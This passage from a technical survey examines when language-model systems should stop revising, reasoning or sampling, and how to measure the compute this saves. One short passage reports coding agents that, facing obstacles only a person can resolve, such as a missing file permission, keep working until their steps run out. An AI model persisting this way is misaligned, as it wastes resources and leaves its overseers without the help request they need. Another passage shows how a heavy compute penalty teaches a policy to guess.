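1. To estimate t and f, it collects repeated votes on many answers and fits two groups with different accept rates. It assumes that the group with the higher rate contains the right answers, so this step needs no labels.
2. To estimate α and β, it uses up to 300 labeled pairs of answers from before and after a revision, and counts how many were repaired or broken.

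The unlabeled step works only if the verifier's verdicts vary between calls. If the verifier always returns the same verdict for the same answer, as a set of unit tests does, the developer has to measure t and f on labeled answers.

Errors in these estimates matter only if they change the decision. With Mistral-7B as the verifier, VRR-Stop estimated the false accept rate at about 5% when it was 71%. Its accuracy was still within half a point of what it would have been with the true rates, because the gain from revising was so far below zero that the errors usually didn't change the decision.

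### A stress test with altered problems

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote, judged and revised answers to 500 GSM8K problems. The researchers deliberately made revision harmful by changing a number or a condition in the copy of the problem used for revision, while the verifier and the final grading used the original. In one problem, they changed a charge for every 10 minutes to a charge for every 17. The first answer, $75, was right, but only four of the eight verifier calls accepted it. Six calls accepted the revised answer, $40, which followed from the altered problem.

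Under this mismatch, a revision corrected 32% of wrong answers and broke 79% of right ones, so b* was 29%. One forced revision cut accuracy from 70.0% to 24.6%, and five cut it to 11.6%. VRR-Stop reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 revisions.

VRR-Stop scored 60.6 points higher than five revisions but only 2.2 points higher than never revising (95% interval −0.4 to 4.8). Nearly all of the 60.6 points therefore come from avoiding revisions that the researchers had sabotaged. A much simpler rule, which stops once more than half of the calls accept the answer, reached 69.0%. VRR-Stop also beat a version that used the true rates instead of estimates, which reached 69.4%, so its estimation errors happened to help.

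VRR-Stop can't predict a change partway through a run. In another test, the researchers cut the first answers short, and two rounds of revision raised accuracy from 45% to 87%. They then began altering the problems, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth round. VRR-Stop, using rates measured in the first round, reached 69.3%. Stopping every problem after the second round would have given 86.7%.

### When the verifier carries almost no information

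VRR-Stop failed with Llama-3-8B, whose verdicts were close to random. The model accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, but the estimate made without labels put its acceptance rate for right answers at 92%. A right answer typically got about three acceptances out of eight. With the true rates, the system would have kept its belief that the answer was right at the starting value of 80%, but the estimated rates cut it to about 0.2%. The system therefore revised right answers, and 94% of those revisions made them wrong. Accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 80.3% for never revising.

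The estimate got worse with more data, rising from 73% with 120 calibration questions to 92% with 300. When the two groups have nearly the same accept rate, many pairs of rates fit the votes about equally well. The method already needs labeled answers to estimate α and β, so a developer could have found the problem by counting the verifier's acceptances on those answers.

For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback called VRR-Guard, which doesn't estimate any of these rates. It keeps the earlier answer unless a new version gets at least five more acceptances out of eight. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the problems altered during revision in every row except the first:

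| Model | t − f | Never revise | Five revisions | VRR-Stop | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original problems | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The fallback restored Llama's accuracy to 79.3%, but it doesn't save compute because the system still makes all five revisions. Once an answer has four acceptances, it cannot be replaced, because a rival would need nine acceptances and the maximum is eight. The system could skip the remaining revisions at that point and return the same answer.

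Five revisions worked best on the original problems. A revision repaired 42% of wrong answers and broke only 2% of right ones, so b* was 95% and there was little to gain from stopping early. The repair rate fell to about 3% by the fifth round, probably because the easy mistakes were gone, so a rule that keeps using the first-round α will overestimate the benefit of later revisions. Since every other row involves deliberate sabotage, the table provides evidence about how the rules behave when revision is harmful, but little evidence about how often revision is harmful in ordinary use.

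### Training a model to revise and to stop

Developers can also train the model to make better revisions. If a run produces two wrong answers and then a right one, training that rewards the whole run also reinforces the wrong answers. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the wrong answers from runs that eventually succeeded and turns each into two kinds of training prompt, one for revising the answer and one for judging whether it is correct.

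For programming, the system stops when a program passes the public tests. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way solved 18.9% of LiveCodeBench's programming problems at the first attempt, 23.8% within four attempts and 29.5% within 32. With ordinary multi-turn training, it solved 19.4%, 21.3% and 25.5%. The advantage within 32 attempts was smaller for Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, which solved 50.9% when trained this way and 49.5% with multi-turn training.

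Mathematics problems have no public tests, so the system uses the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities near the end of each answer. From the third attempt on, it stops if the latest answer's confidence is high enough relative to the earlier ones. If it reaches the limit without stopping, it returns the most confident answer. Liu and colleagues compared this with an ideal rule that stops at the first correct answer, which a real system couldn't do. For the trained Qwen2.5-7B, with up to four attempts, accuracy was:

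| Benchmark | First attempt | Stopping on confidence | Stopping at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.9% | 19.6% | 25.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 15.1% | 22.3% |
| MATH-500 | 76.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |

The ideal rule stops the system once its answer is correct, so revision never lowers accuracy. On MATH-500, the model solved nearly 9% more of the problems within four attempts, but stopping by the confidence rule preserved none of that gain.

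*SVR* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) trains the stopping signal directly. After each answer, the model writes a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure) and a confidence. The system stops if the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85, and otherwise asks for a revision, up to ten turns in total. Training runs always last three turns, so the model also learns from turns after the point where it would have stopped. Training rewards right answers, successful repairs and accurate confidence, and penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one or confidently endorsing a wrong answer.

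With Qwen3.5-2B, SVR averaged 56.3% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, using an average of 2.99 turns. Stopping the same trained model after a fixed number of turns on every problem gave at most 45.0%. Much of the difference comes from stopping before the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. On GSM8K, the model gave a correct answer at some point in ten turns on 92.5% of problems, but its tenth answer was correct on only 73.6%. SVR's stopping rule got 81.3%.

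Roughly a third of its early stops were wrong, despite the 0.85 threshold. Across the benchmarks, 86.3% of all questions ended early, and 29.9% of all questions ended early on a wrong answer. Not all of these wrong stops were premature in the sense used here, because some of the questions would have ended wrong anyway.

Raising the stopping threshold above 0.85 lowered accuracy. A stricter threshold makes a system revise more, and it may change answers that were already right. If the system draws independent answers instead, the main effect is more draws, provided higher scores indicate better answers.

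REVES and SVR used different models and tests, so their accuracies aren't comparable. The closest baseline to SVR was a vote over ten independent answers from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The vote was right 56.4% of the time, almost the same as SVR, but used about twice as many tokens. A vote over five answers used nearly the same number of tokens as SVR and was right 52.9% of the time.

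### Naming the failed test

If a reliable test rejects an answer, b is close to zero, so a revision is unlikely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Revising is then worthwhile if α is high enough to justify the compute, and α depends on what the feedback contains.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this with coding agents that carry out 20 successive requests on the same software project. Hidden tests check the work after every request. When a request failed, the researchers either sent a bare message that verification had failed or added the names of the failing tests. They also tried repeating the bare message after each failed repair. When the agent received the message in the same conversation, it repaired this share of the failures:

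| Feedback | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection, one round | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Failing tests named, one round | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Bare rejection, up to three rounds | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Bare rejection, up to eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |

Naming the tests once helped about as much as three rejections that didn't name them. Repeating a rejection without naming the tests soon stopped being worthwhile. For GPT-5.6, the chance of repairing a request that was still failing fell from 30% in the first round to 12% in the second and about 2% in the eighth. Repaired failures took a median of 16.5 model calls, compared with 78 for those never repaired.

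The advantage of naming the tests was larger when the repair happened in a new conversation, where the agent had no memory of writing the code. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of failures in one round with the tests named, compared with 16.8% after one bare rejection and 28.8% after up to four bare rejections. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 37.1%, 12.6% and 14.4%. But naming the tests also led to more damage elsewhere in the project. Repairs broke a previously passing test in about 12% of rounds for both models, compared with 7% and 5% after a bare rejection. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agents' larger changes.

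The same study also measured the damage from false alarms by rejecting correct work at random. When the repair request came in the same conversation, the unnecessary round broke the work only 1.4% of the time for GPT-5.6 and 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 repaired 29% of real failures in that experiment, which puts b* at about 95%. A system using it could therefore reasonably request a repair even when the work is probably right, if compute is cheap. In new conversations, with one correct submission in ten rejected, unnecessary repairs broke between 3.5% and 11.4% of the correct work they were applied to, depending on which of five models was used.

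Revision can't fix some failures because the agent lacks something that only a person can provide, such as permission to edit a file. In these cases α is zero, and the agent should stop and ask for help. In *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a third of coding runs with such an obstacle continued until they ran out of steps.

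## Does learning when to halt beat a fixed rule?

In most of the rules so far, a developer chooses a score, a vote or a belief to compare with a threshold. A halting policy instead learns from recorded runs when to stop. Some learn a probability of stopping at each step, while others predict the gain from continuing or whether the final answer has already appeared. A policy can control how many times a network applies its layers before producing any output, how long a chain of reasoning runs, or how many answers a search examines. Evidence about one of these uses may not apply to the others.

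### Halting inside a network

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets a network update its internal state several times before it reads the next input. After each update the network produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and it stops once the scores add up to at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. With scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, it stops after the third update. It then averages its three outputs with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, where the last weight is the remainder, 1 − 0.7.

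If training only reduced errors, the network would make as many updates as it could. Graves therefore adds a "ponder cost", which is the sum of the number of updates and the remainder, multiplied by a time penalty. In this example the sum is 3.3. Raising the first score to 0.4 shrinks the remainder to 0.2 and the sum to 3.2. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) explains that the penalty pushes up every halting score before the last, which makes the network stop sooner.

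*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) instead treats each score as the probability of stopping at that step if the network hasn't stopped already. The scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 then give probabilities of 0.3, 0.28 and 0.21 of stopping at the first three steps, with 0.21 left for later ones. Training averages the errors across steps, weighted by these probabilities, so each step has to produce a good output by itself. PonderNet replaces the ponder cost with a penalty for departing from a geometric distribution, which has the same chance of stopping at every step. A chance of 0.2, for example, pulls the network toward an average of five steps.

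Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, show why such a network could beat a fixed number of steps. Suppose a tenth of decisions need eight steps and the rest need one. A network that recognizes the hard ones gives every decision the steps it needs and averages 1.7 steps. A schedule with the same average that assigns one or eight steps regardless of difficulty gives only a tenth of the hard decisions enough steps. This example is idealized, because a real network has to learn which decisions are hard. On twelve tasks, mostly in control and robotics, a learned halting rule averaged 3.3 of a possible eight steps. Compared with the best fixed depth for each task, it earned more reward on seven tasks, the same on one and less on four. Only three of the seven gains were statistically significant.

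### The value of continuing

A rule that stops when the current answer is probably right ignores what more reasoning would bring. Suppose two chains of reasoning have each reached an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Another 500 tokens would raise the first chance to 90% and leave the second unchanged, and those tokens cost 0.1 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Continuing is worth 0.80 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, so the system should continue only in the first. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) writes the general rule as

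V = max{A, E[V′ − λ × extra tokens]}

where A is the chance that the current answer is right, V′ is the value after one more reasoning step and λ is the price per token. The system stops when A is at least as large as the second term. The paper proves that a policy based only on the chance of correctness can do arbitrarily worse than this rule, even with the best possible threshold.

The second term is hard to estimate. Using the payoff at the best later stopping point in a recorded run overstates the value of continuing, because a running system can't identify which later answer is right. Suppose the current answer is right with probability 0.6, and the system can take one or two more steps. Each step reduces the payoff by 0.05 and produces a new answer with an independent 50% chance of being right. The system can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

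| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Stop now | 0.60 |
| Continue, then stop at the best point in hindsight | 0.69 |
| Continue, then stop after one step | 0.45 |
| Continue, then stop after two steps | 0.40 |

Continuing looks better by 0.09 under the hindsight label, but a real policy that continues loses at least 0.15. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of this kind to train agents that decide how many tools to acquire, and weights each mistake by the payoff it loses. Training therefore focuses on the mistakes that lose the most, but each weight is still calculated as if every later decision will be perfect.

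A policy that learns a probability of stopping can avoid the problem. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) records complete runs, notes whether the agent's action would have been right at each checkpoint, and adjusts the stopping probabilities to maximize the average discounted result. The average is weighted by the policy's own probability of stopping at each point, so it doesn't assume knowledge of the best stopping point. The policy also takes the discount as an input, so a developer can change the tradeoff between accuracy and token use without retraining. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) first learns to predict the outcomes of stopping, without any penalty for token use, and then trains the stopping decision for a particular penalty.

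*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at every token, whether the model has already reached the answer it will finally give. Reasoning ends when most of the last ten predictions are "yes". This shortened reasoning by 14 to 55% on average across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Because the training labels depend on the model's final answer, right or wrong, the classifier can end reasoning on a wrong answer, as can the matching probe in thought calibration.

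### Training on the policy's own continuations

*STARE* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of continuing by replaying recorded runs under the policy being trained. In the example above, training would start with a policy that never stops early, so continuing from the first answer is worth 0.40. One step later, stopping is worth 0.45 and continuing 0.40, so the improved policy stops there. The next round therefore values continuing from the first answer at 0.45, still below the 0.60 from stopping immediately.

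They apply this to agents that answer multiple-choice questions about long videos by searching in rounds and taking timestamped notes. Before each new action, the policy predicts the difference in loss between stopping now and continuing until the policy would stop. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, plus 0.1 times the ratio of tokens used to the average for a full run. Stopping a run doesn't change its earlier steps, so one recorded run per question supplies the labels for every policy. The predictor is a small set of decision trees that use 17 features, such as how much of the video the notes cover and how long ago the agent last found something relevant.

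When the policy stops a run, the system looks again at 16 video frames from the moments in the notes, and sometimes at 16 more, before it answers. The researchers trained the policy on one agent, one model and one benchmark, then used it unchanged in 18 combinations of two agents, three models and three benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all 18, by 1.3 to 19.8 points, and token use fell by 37 to 76%. On average, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 58.3% with 58.5% fewer tokens. Results were similar in a live test on two of the benchmarks, where running time fell by 60%.

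The second look at the frames, rather than the stopping policy, accounts for the gain in accuracy. When the agents answered from their notes at the same stopping points, accuracy was 46.6%, below that of the full runs. To compare stopping rules fairly, Du and colleagues gave them all the second look:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Fixed number of rounds | 55.8% | 54.5% |
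| Fixed token budget | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| Best later answer (Stop-RAG) | 58.0% | 44.7% |
| No early stopping | 59.7% | −12.0% |

The learned policy was more accurate and used fewer tokens than both fixed rules, even though the researchers tuned the fixed rules separately for each agent and model. Stop-RAG, a rule whose training label uses the best later answer, saved fewer tokens, as expected if that label overstates the benefit of continuing. But this version of Stop-RAG also calls the model at every checkpoint, and its label doesn't account for token use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the best later answer.

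### When a learned rule beats a fixed token budget

Dong and colleagues tested this question most directly, using single chains of reasoning. They compared a fixed budget with a learned rule, LearnStop, and held both to a 5% limit on lost-correct risk, the share of questions on which stopping early loses a correct answer. The fixed budget cuts off every chain after the same number of tokens. LearnStop prompts the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints and predicts whether stopping is safe from eight features, including the model's confidence and how often the answer has changed.

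In one example, Qwen3-32B was asked for a person's age in ten years. Its answers at successive checkpoints were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The correct answer, 109, first appeared after 512 tokens, and the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Stopping at 256 tokens would have produced a wrong answer.

They tested four open models, two from the Qwen3 family and two smaller ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in 15 combinations of model and task. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. These are some of the token savings:

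| Task and model | Fixed budget | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 20.5% | 22.7% |

LearnStop did best where some questions need far more reasoning than others. On GPQA Diamond, the Qwen3 models needed more than about 6,000 to 7,500 tokens to settle on the right answer for a tenth of the questions they eventually got right. A fixed budget has to be long enough for most of these, so it saves little on the rest. On MMLU-Pro, the models got 18 to 41% of questions wrong even with full reasoning. A fixed budget shortens every long chain, and shortening the chains for those questions can't lose a correct answer.

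LearnStop's savings also depended on its training label. It is trained to predict whether stopping would give a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning would get right, so it counts stopping as safe when full reasoning would fail anyway. Training the same classifier to predict whether the current answer is correct reduced its savings by 3.6 to 9.7 points on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models. Simpler rules that use a single signal, such as confidence, saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations.

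A learned rule's checkpoints also use extra tokens. If the server keeps the earlier reasoning in memory, a provisional answer takes only a few. Otherwise the system has to resend the reasoning each time. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, the 14-checkpoint rule lost its advantage once a resent token cost 2.6 to 7.9% as much as a generated one. At 25%, roughly what a service without caching charges, the fixed budget was better in all 15 combinations. Using fewer checkpoints helps at such prices but gives up some of the savings when checks are nearly free.

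The better rule also changed in 8 of the 15 combinations as the permitted loss rose from 5% to 20%. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend testing both rules on labeled questions from the intended task and using the cheaper one that passes. At the three prices they tried, this method came within 4.0 points of the better rule, except on GPQA Diamond, where it had only 99 calibration questions and fell short by up to 11.6 points. Always using LearnStop fell short by up to 27.4 points.

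LearnStop can fairly quickly save as many tokens as it takes to generate its training data. In the seven combinations where the learned rule beat the fixed budget, saving the tokens used to generate 50 training examples took 330 to 1,480 requests, not counting the work of labeling. But in four of those seven, a rule trained on 50 examples kept less than half of its advantage over the fixed budget.

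### A looped model and two ways to set the threshold

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times, so it can stop after fewer loops on easy questions. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) studies Ouro-1.4B, which makes up to four loops and has a built-in halting gate similar to PonderNet's. The paper compares this gate with a small trained probe that predicts whether the model's answer will stay the same in all later loops.

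He set each method's threshold on development questions in two ways. The lenient procedure allowed an estimated accuracy loss of up to 1 point. The strict one also required the upper end of a 95% confidence bound on the loss to be within 1 point. Averaged over 4,750 test questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks, weighted equally, the savings in loops were:

| Halting signal | Lenient procedure | Strict procedure |
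|---|---|---|
| Built-in gate | 35.9% | 18.6% |
| Trained probe | 33.7% | 23.9% |

The preferred method depended on the procedure. Under the lenient procedure, five of the six combinations of method and benchmark exceeded the 1-point limit on the test questions, so the gate's lead there is weak evidence for it. Under the strict procedure, a fixed number of loops for each benchmark saved 8.3%, while an untrained rule that stops when the probabilities of the answer options barely change between loops saved 23.8%. Adapting the stopping point to each question clearly helped, but training the probe added almost nothing.

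Most of these results come from a simulation. Pagadala ran every test question through all four loops, stored the results and calculated where each rule would have stopped. He also tested three rules on 600 development questions by actually stopping the model early, and all 1,800 decisions matched the simulation. The savings are measured in loops, not time. Ouro's released code always runs every loop and then chooses which loop's output to use, so its gate doesn't currently save any computation.

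### New tasks, wrong labels and heavy penalties

STARE's policy worked on new agents and benchmarks, but all of them involved multiple-choice questions about videos. The policy also has no guarantee about lost answers. The other learned rules transferred less well. With one threshold for all tasks, Pagadala's probe lost 3.3 points of accuracy on Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, because it stopped after two loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions.

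When Dong and colleagues moved their rules to new tasks, LearnStop broke the 5% limit as often as the fixed budget did, mostly on tasks that need longer reasoning. In the move from GSM8K to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, LearnStop lost 21.6% of questions and the fixed budget lost 22.6%. Using features of each question therefore didn't make the learned rule safer on new tasks. With the Qwen3 models, retraining the classifier as well as recalibrating the threshold raised LearnStop's average saving from 23.1% to 28.2%.

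Labels from an imperfect verifier cause an error that recalibrating on more of the same labels can't fix. In the earlier example with a 67% ceiling, a third of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. If its verdicts are also used as the training labels, every accepted answer counts as right, and the policy learns that stopping on one is worth 1 when it is worth 0.67. Hegazy et al. avoid this by judging accepted answers with a separate, trusted check. Du et al. and Dong et al. graded answers against known correct ones, so their results don't show how much harm training on a verifier's labels would do.

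A heavy penalty on computation can teach a policy to guess. Suppose 500 more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 30% to 90% on an easy question, while 5,000 more would raise it from 10% to 60% on a hard one. If a right answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.15 per thousand tokens, continuing raises the expected reward by 0.525 on the easy question and lowers it by 0.25 on the hard one. The best policy under this reward answers the hard question immediately and is wrong 90% of the time. Limiting the number of questions lost by stopping early restricts such guessing, because it counts every question that the policy gets wrong but full reasoning would have got right.

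The effect of a penalty can also be abrupt. When Du and colleagues halved their penalty, the retrained policy used slightly more tokens than the original agents. When they quadrupled it, savings stayed at about 58%, perhaps because the policy can't stop before the agent has recorded some evidence.

### From loops and chains to a search over answers

None of these experiments trained a policy to stop drawing independent candidates that a verifier scores. In that setting, Dughmi and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold is optimal if the system knows the distribution of scores and how likely each score is to indicate a correct answer. This policy runs the resource-intensive correctness check on a new candidate only when its chance of being correct is high enough, and saving earlier candidates to check later brings no benefit. Learning could help when the score distribution and these probabilities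 are unknown and vary between questions, as they usually do, but a learned policy would have to beat a threshold rule that also updates its estimates as it draws candidates.

Results from looped networks may also fail to carry over to a search over answers. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, found that the number of loops used in training changes what the network learns to compute. On binary addition, randomly varying that number made results on longer inputs more consistent between training runs. A rule that stops a search over answers can't produce this benefit because it leaves the generator unchanged. A direct test would record many scored candidates per question, train a stopping policy on them with known correct answers, and compare it with a tuned first-accept threshold at the same error rate.

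## How should the savings from adaptive stopping be measured?

Stopping rules have to be compared on accuracy and compute together, because almost any rule can save compute by accepting worse answers. Researchers usually do this with a compute-accuracy curve. They run a rule at many thresholds on questions with known answers, then plot accuracy against average compute per question for each threshold. A fixed rule, which uses the same number of draws for every question, gives a second curve with one point for each number of draws. At the same average compute, the rule with the higher curve is better. If a rule can give up, researchers also have to report how many questions it answered, since declining hard questions raises accuracy on the rest.

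### One point can mislead

*Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares an adaptive rule with a fixed eight draws per question. On the MATH benchmark, the adaptive rule made 10.8% fewer draws with one small model and 14.5% fewer with another, and lost a little accuracy. But always making seven draws would save 12.5% and probably lose a little accuracy too. Making seven draws on a random 86% of questions and eight on the rest would save almost exactly 10.8%. Comparing the adaptive rule only with eight draws therefore doesn't show whether adapting to the question helped.

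A comparison at a single token budget can mislead, because the method that does better at one budget may do worse at another. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a token budget among questions according to how much reasoning each is predicted to need. This beat an equal split at averages of 16 to 96 tokens per question but did worse at higher budgets.

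Savings should be measured against the best fixed budget, because a full run usually wastes so much that any cutoff looks good. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared an adaptive rule with both baselines on seven reasoning models and five multiple-choice benchmarks. After each cutoff, a much cheaper model read the last part of the reasoning and picked an answer. Compared with full reasoning, the adaptive rule saved 71.3% of the cost and lost 0.58 points of accuracy, while a fixed token limit, tuned for each model and benchmark, saved 63.3% and lost 0.13 points. Adapting therefore added 8 points of savings and lost another 0.45 points of accuracy, and on MMLU-Pro it added nothing.

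Another model may be an even better baseline. On four subsets of the questions, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna by itself at low reasoning effort. It cost less than each of the seven reasoning models with a fixed limit of 1,500 tokens, and was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons.

Kalayci and colleagues found a saving of 15 to 35%. This saving is smaller than many others partly because the researchers compared their rule with a fixed N that reached the same reward.

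### Choosing thresholds on other questions

If a researcher tries many thresholds and reports the best result, some of that result is luck. Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the researcher tests each on a separate set of 100 questions. The best one will score about 78.6% on average. Testing all of them on the same questions makes their errors similar and reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

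Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing each setting on four fifths of the questions and measuring it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every question had been tested. They chose the setting that used the least compute while losing at most 1 point of accuracy on the questions used for selection. On the unseen GPQA Diamond questions, the adaptive rule lost 2.59 points and the fixed limit lost 0.83. The baseline's settings also need to be chosen on separate data, and *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* selects its fixed budgets on a separate validation set.

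The method of averaging also affects the reported savings. Across Wang and colleagues' 35 model-benchmark combinations, the average cost with a 1,500-token limit was 29.2% of the average cost of full reasoning. Calculating the percentage for each combination before averaging gives 34.5%. The first figure gives more weight to expensive combinations and is closer to what a developer with that mix of work would pay.

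### What to count

The number of draws leaves out much of the work. A full count includes:

- every token the generator writes, including attempts the system abandons and provisional answers it requests only to decide whether to stop;
- every verifier call, including those that reject an answer;
- the processor time for running unit tests or a proof checker;
- the answers and labels used to set the threshold.

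Provisional answers can be short or very long. In Dong and colleagues' example about a person's age, a rule that checks at every checkpoint and stops after 768 tokens of reasoning generates only 28 more tokens for its checks. In programming, a provisional answer is a whole program and can take thousands of tokens. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten early-stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks, counting the tokens for both checking and answering. No method was best in every case, and the methods had particular trouble balancing accuracy and token use on programming and factual questions.

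Calibration is one-time work, so it matters less the longer the threshold stays in use. Suppose a developer draws 16 answers to each of 500 labeled questions, for a total of 8,000 draws. A rule that saves three draws per question makes up for these after about 2,670 questions, not counting the work of labeling. A new generator or a new kind of question may require calibrating again.

Verifier calls can cancel the saving altogether. Suppose the baseline makes ten draws and takes a majority vote, which costs practically nothing. An adaptive rule makes seven draws on average, a 30% saving, but has a judge check each one at half the cost of a draw. The total is 7 + 7 × 0.5 = 10.5, or 5% more than the baseline. The result depends on the cost of a check:

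| Cost of one check, in draws | Total for seven draws and seven checks | Change from ten draws and a free vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.14 | −29% |
| 0.43 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | +5% |
| 1.55 | 17.85 | +79% |

If the baseline were best-of-10 with the same judge, it would also run ten checks, and the adaptive rule would still save 30%. A paper can therefore correctly report a saving over best-of-N even when its system uses more compute than a simple vote.

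### Cheap and expensive verifiers

The first and last rows of the table correspond to two real verifiers. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to write 32 answers to each 2025 AIME problem. Scoring the answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that returns one score per answer added 2.0% to the computation. Checking them once with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, took over 50% more computation than writing them.

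Returning the answer that the low-compute verifier scored highest gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. A combined method averages the scores of all the attempts that gave the same answer and subtracts a penalty if there were few of them. It reached 69.1%, 2.5 points more than majority voting, with 2% more computation.

Heimdall's checks became worthwhile only with a large compute budget. In its most efficient setting, with two checks per answer, it overtook the low-compute combined methods at a budget slightly larger than the compute needed to write 32 answers. Below that budget, Montgomery and colleagues gained more from additional answers than from better checks. They fixed the number of draws in advance, so these results concern how much compute verifiers use and don't directly test stopping rules.

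### Three rules at equal expected draws

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, an October 2026 paper by Eric Korman, is a good example of comparing stopping rules at equal budgets. The generator is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. The verifier is a modified copy trained to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the question and the answer. The score rises with the probability that the verifier assigns to the actual reasoning given the answer.

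Korman compared three rules, each with a limit of 32 draws:

1. The verifier rule is a first-accept rule that uses this score.
2. The vote rule stops when one answer leads every other by m votes.
3. The length rule returns the first answer whose reasoning is no longer than L tokens.

He varied each setting, replayed the same random orders of answers for all three rules, and compared them where they made about the same number of draws on average. In Countdown, the model has to combine four given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly:

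| Average draws | Countdown: verifier | Countdown: vote | Countdown: length | GSM8K: verifier | GSM8K: vote | GSM8K: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 76.7% | 60.6% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| About 4 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 75.2% | 74.6% | 69.8% |
| About 8 | 96.8% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| 32 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 86.9% | 76.5% | 75.4% | 69.9% |

On Countdown, the verifier rule did better with two draws than the vote did with 32. On GSM8K, it had a clear advantage only at two draws.

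The comparison counts draws but not verifier passes. A pass takes less work than a draw because the verifier only reads text that the generator has already written. If a pass took as much work as a draw, the Countdown result would still hold, since four draws with four passes give 96.2%, compared with 74.0% for a vote over eight draws. But the GSM8K result would not hold, because two draws with two passes give 74.7%, practically the same as the 74.6% from a vote over four draws.

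The table also covers only questions whose 32 stored answers included both right and wrong ones. This makes the differences between rules easier to see, but it leaves out questions the model never solves, where a strict verifier would use all 32 draws. The average number of draws over all questions could be quite different, so a developer can't read the expected saving from this table.

### Compute and delay

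Drawing one candidate at a time uses the fewest draws but can keep the user waiting longest. On one Nvidia H100 processor, Montgomery and colleagues' generator took 273 seconds to write one answer to an AIME problem and 288 seconds to write four at once, because a single answer leaves most of the processor idle. Sixteen at once took 783 seconds, and eight took 448, which is less than the 546 seconds it would take to write two one after the other.

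Suppose each draw has a 30% chance of being accepted, and the system draws in batches until a batch contains an accepted answer. Using these measured times, and ignoring the time for verification, the results are:

| Batch size | Average draws | Average wait | Wait that 95% of questions stay within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 15 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 2 | 3.9 | 9 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 4 | 5.3 | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
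| 8 | 8.5 | 8 minutes | 15 minutes |
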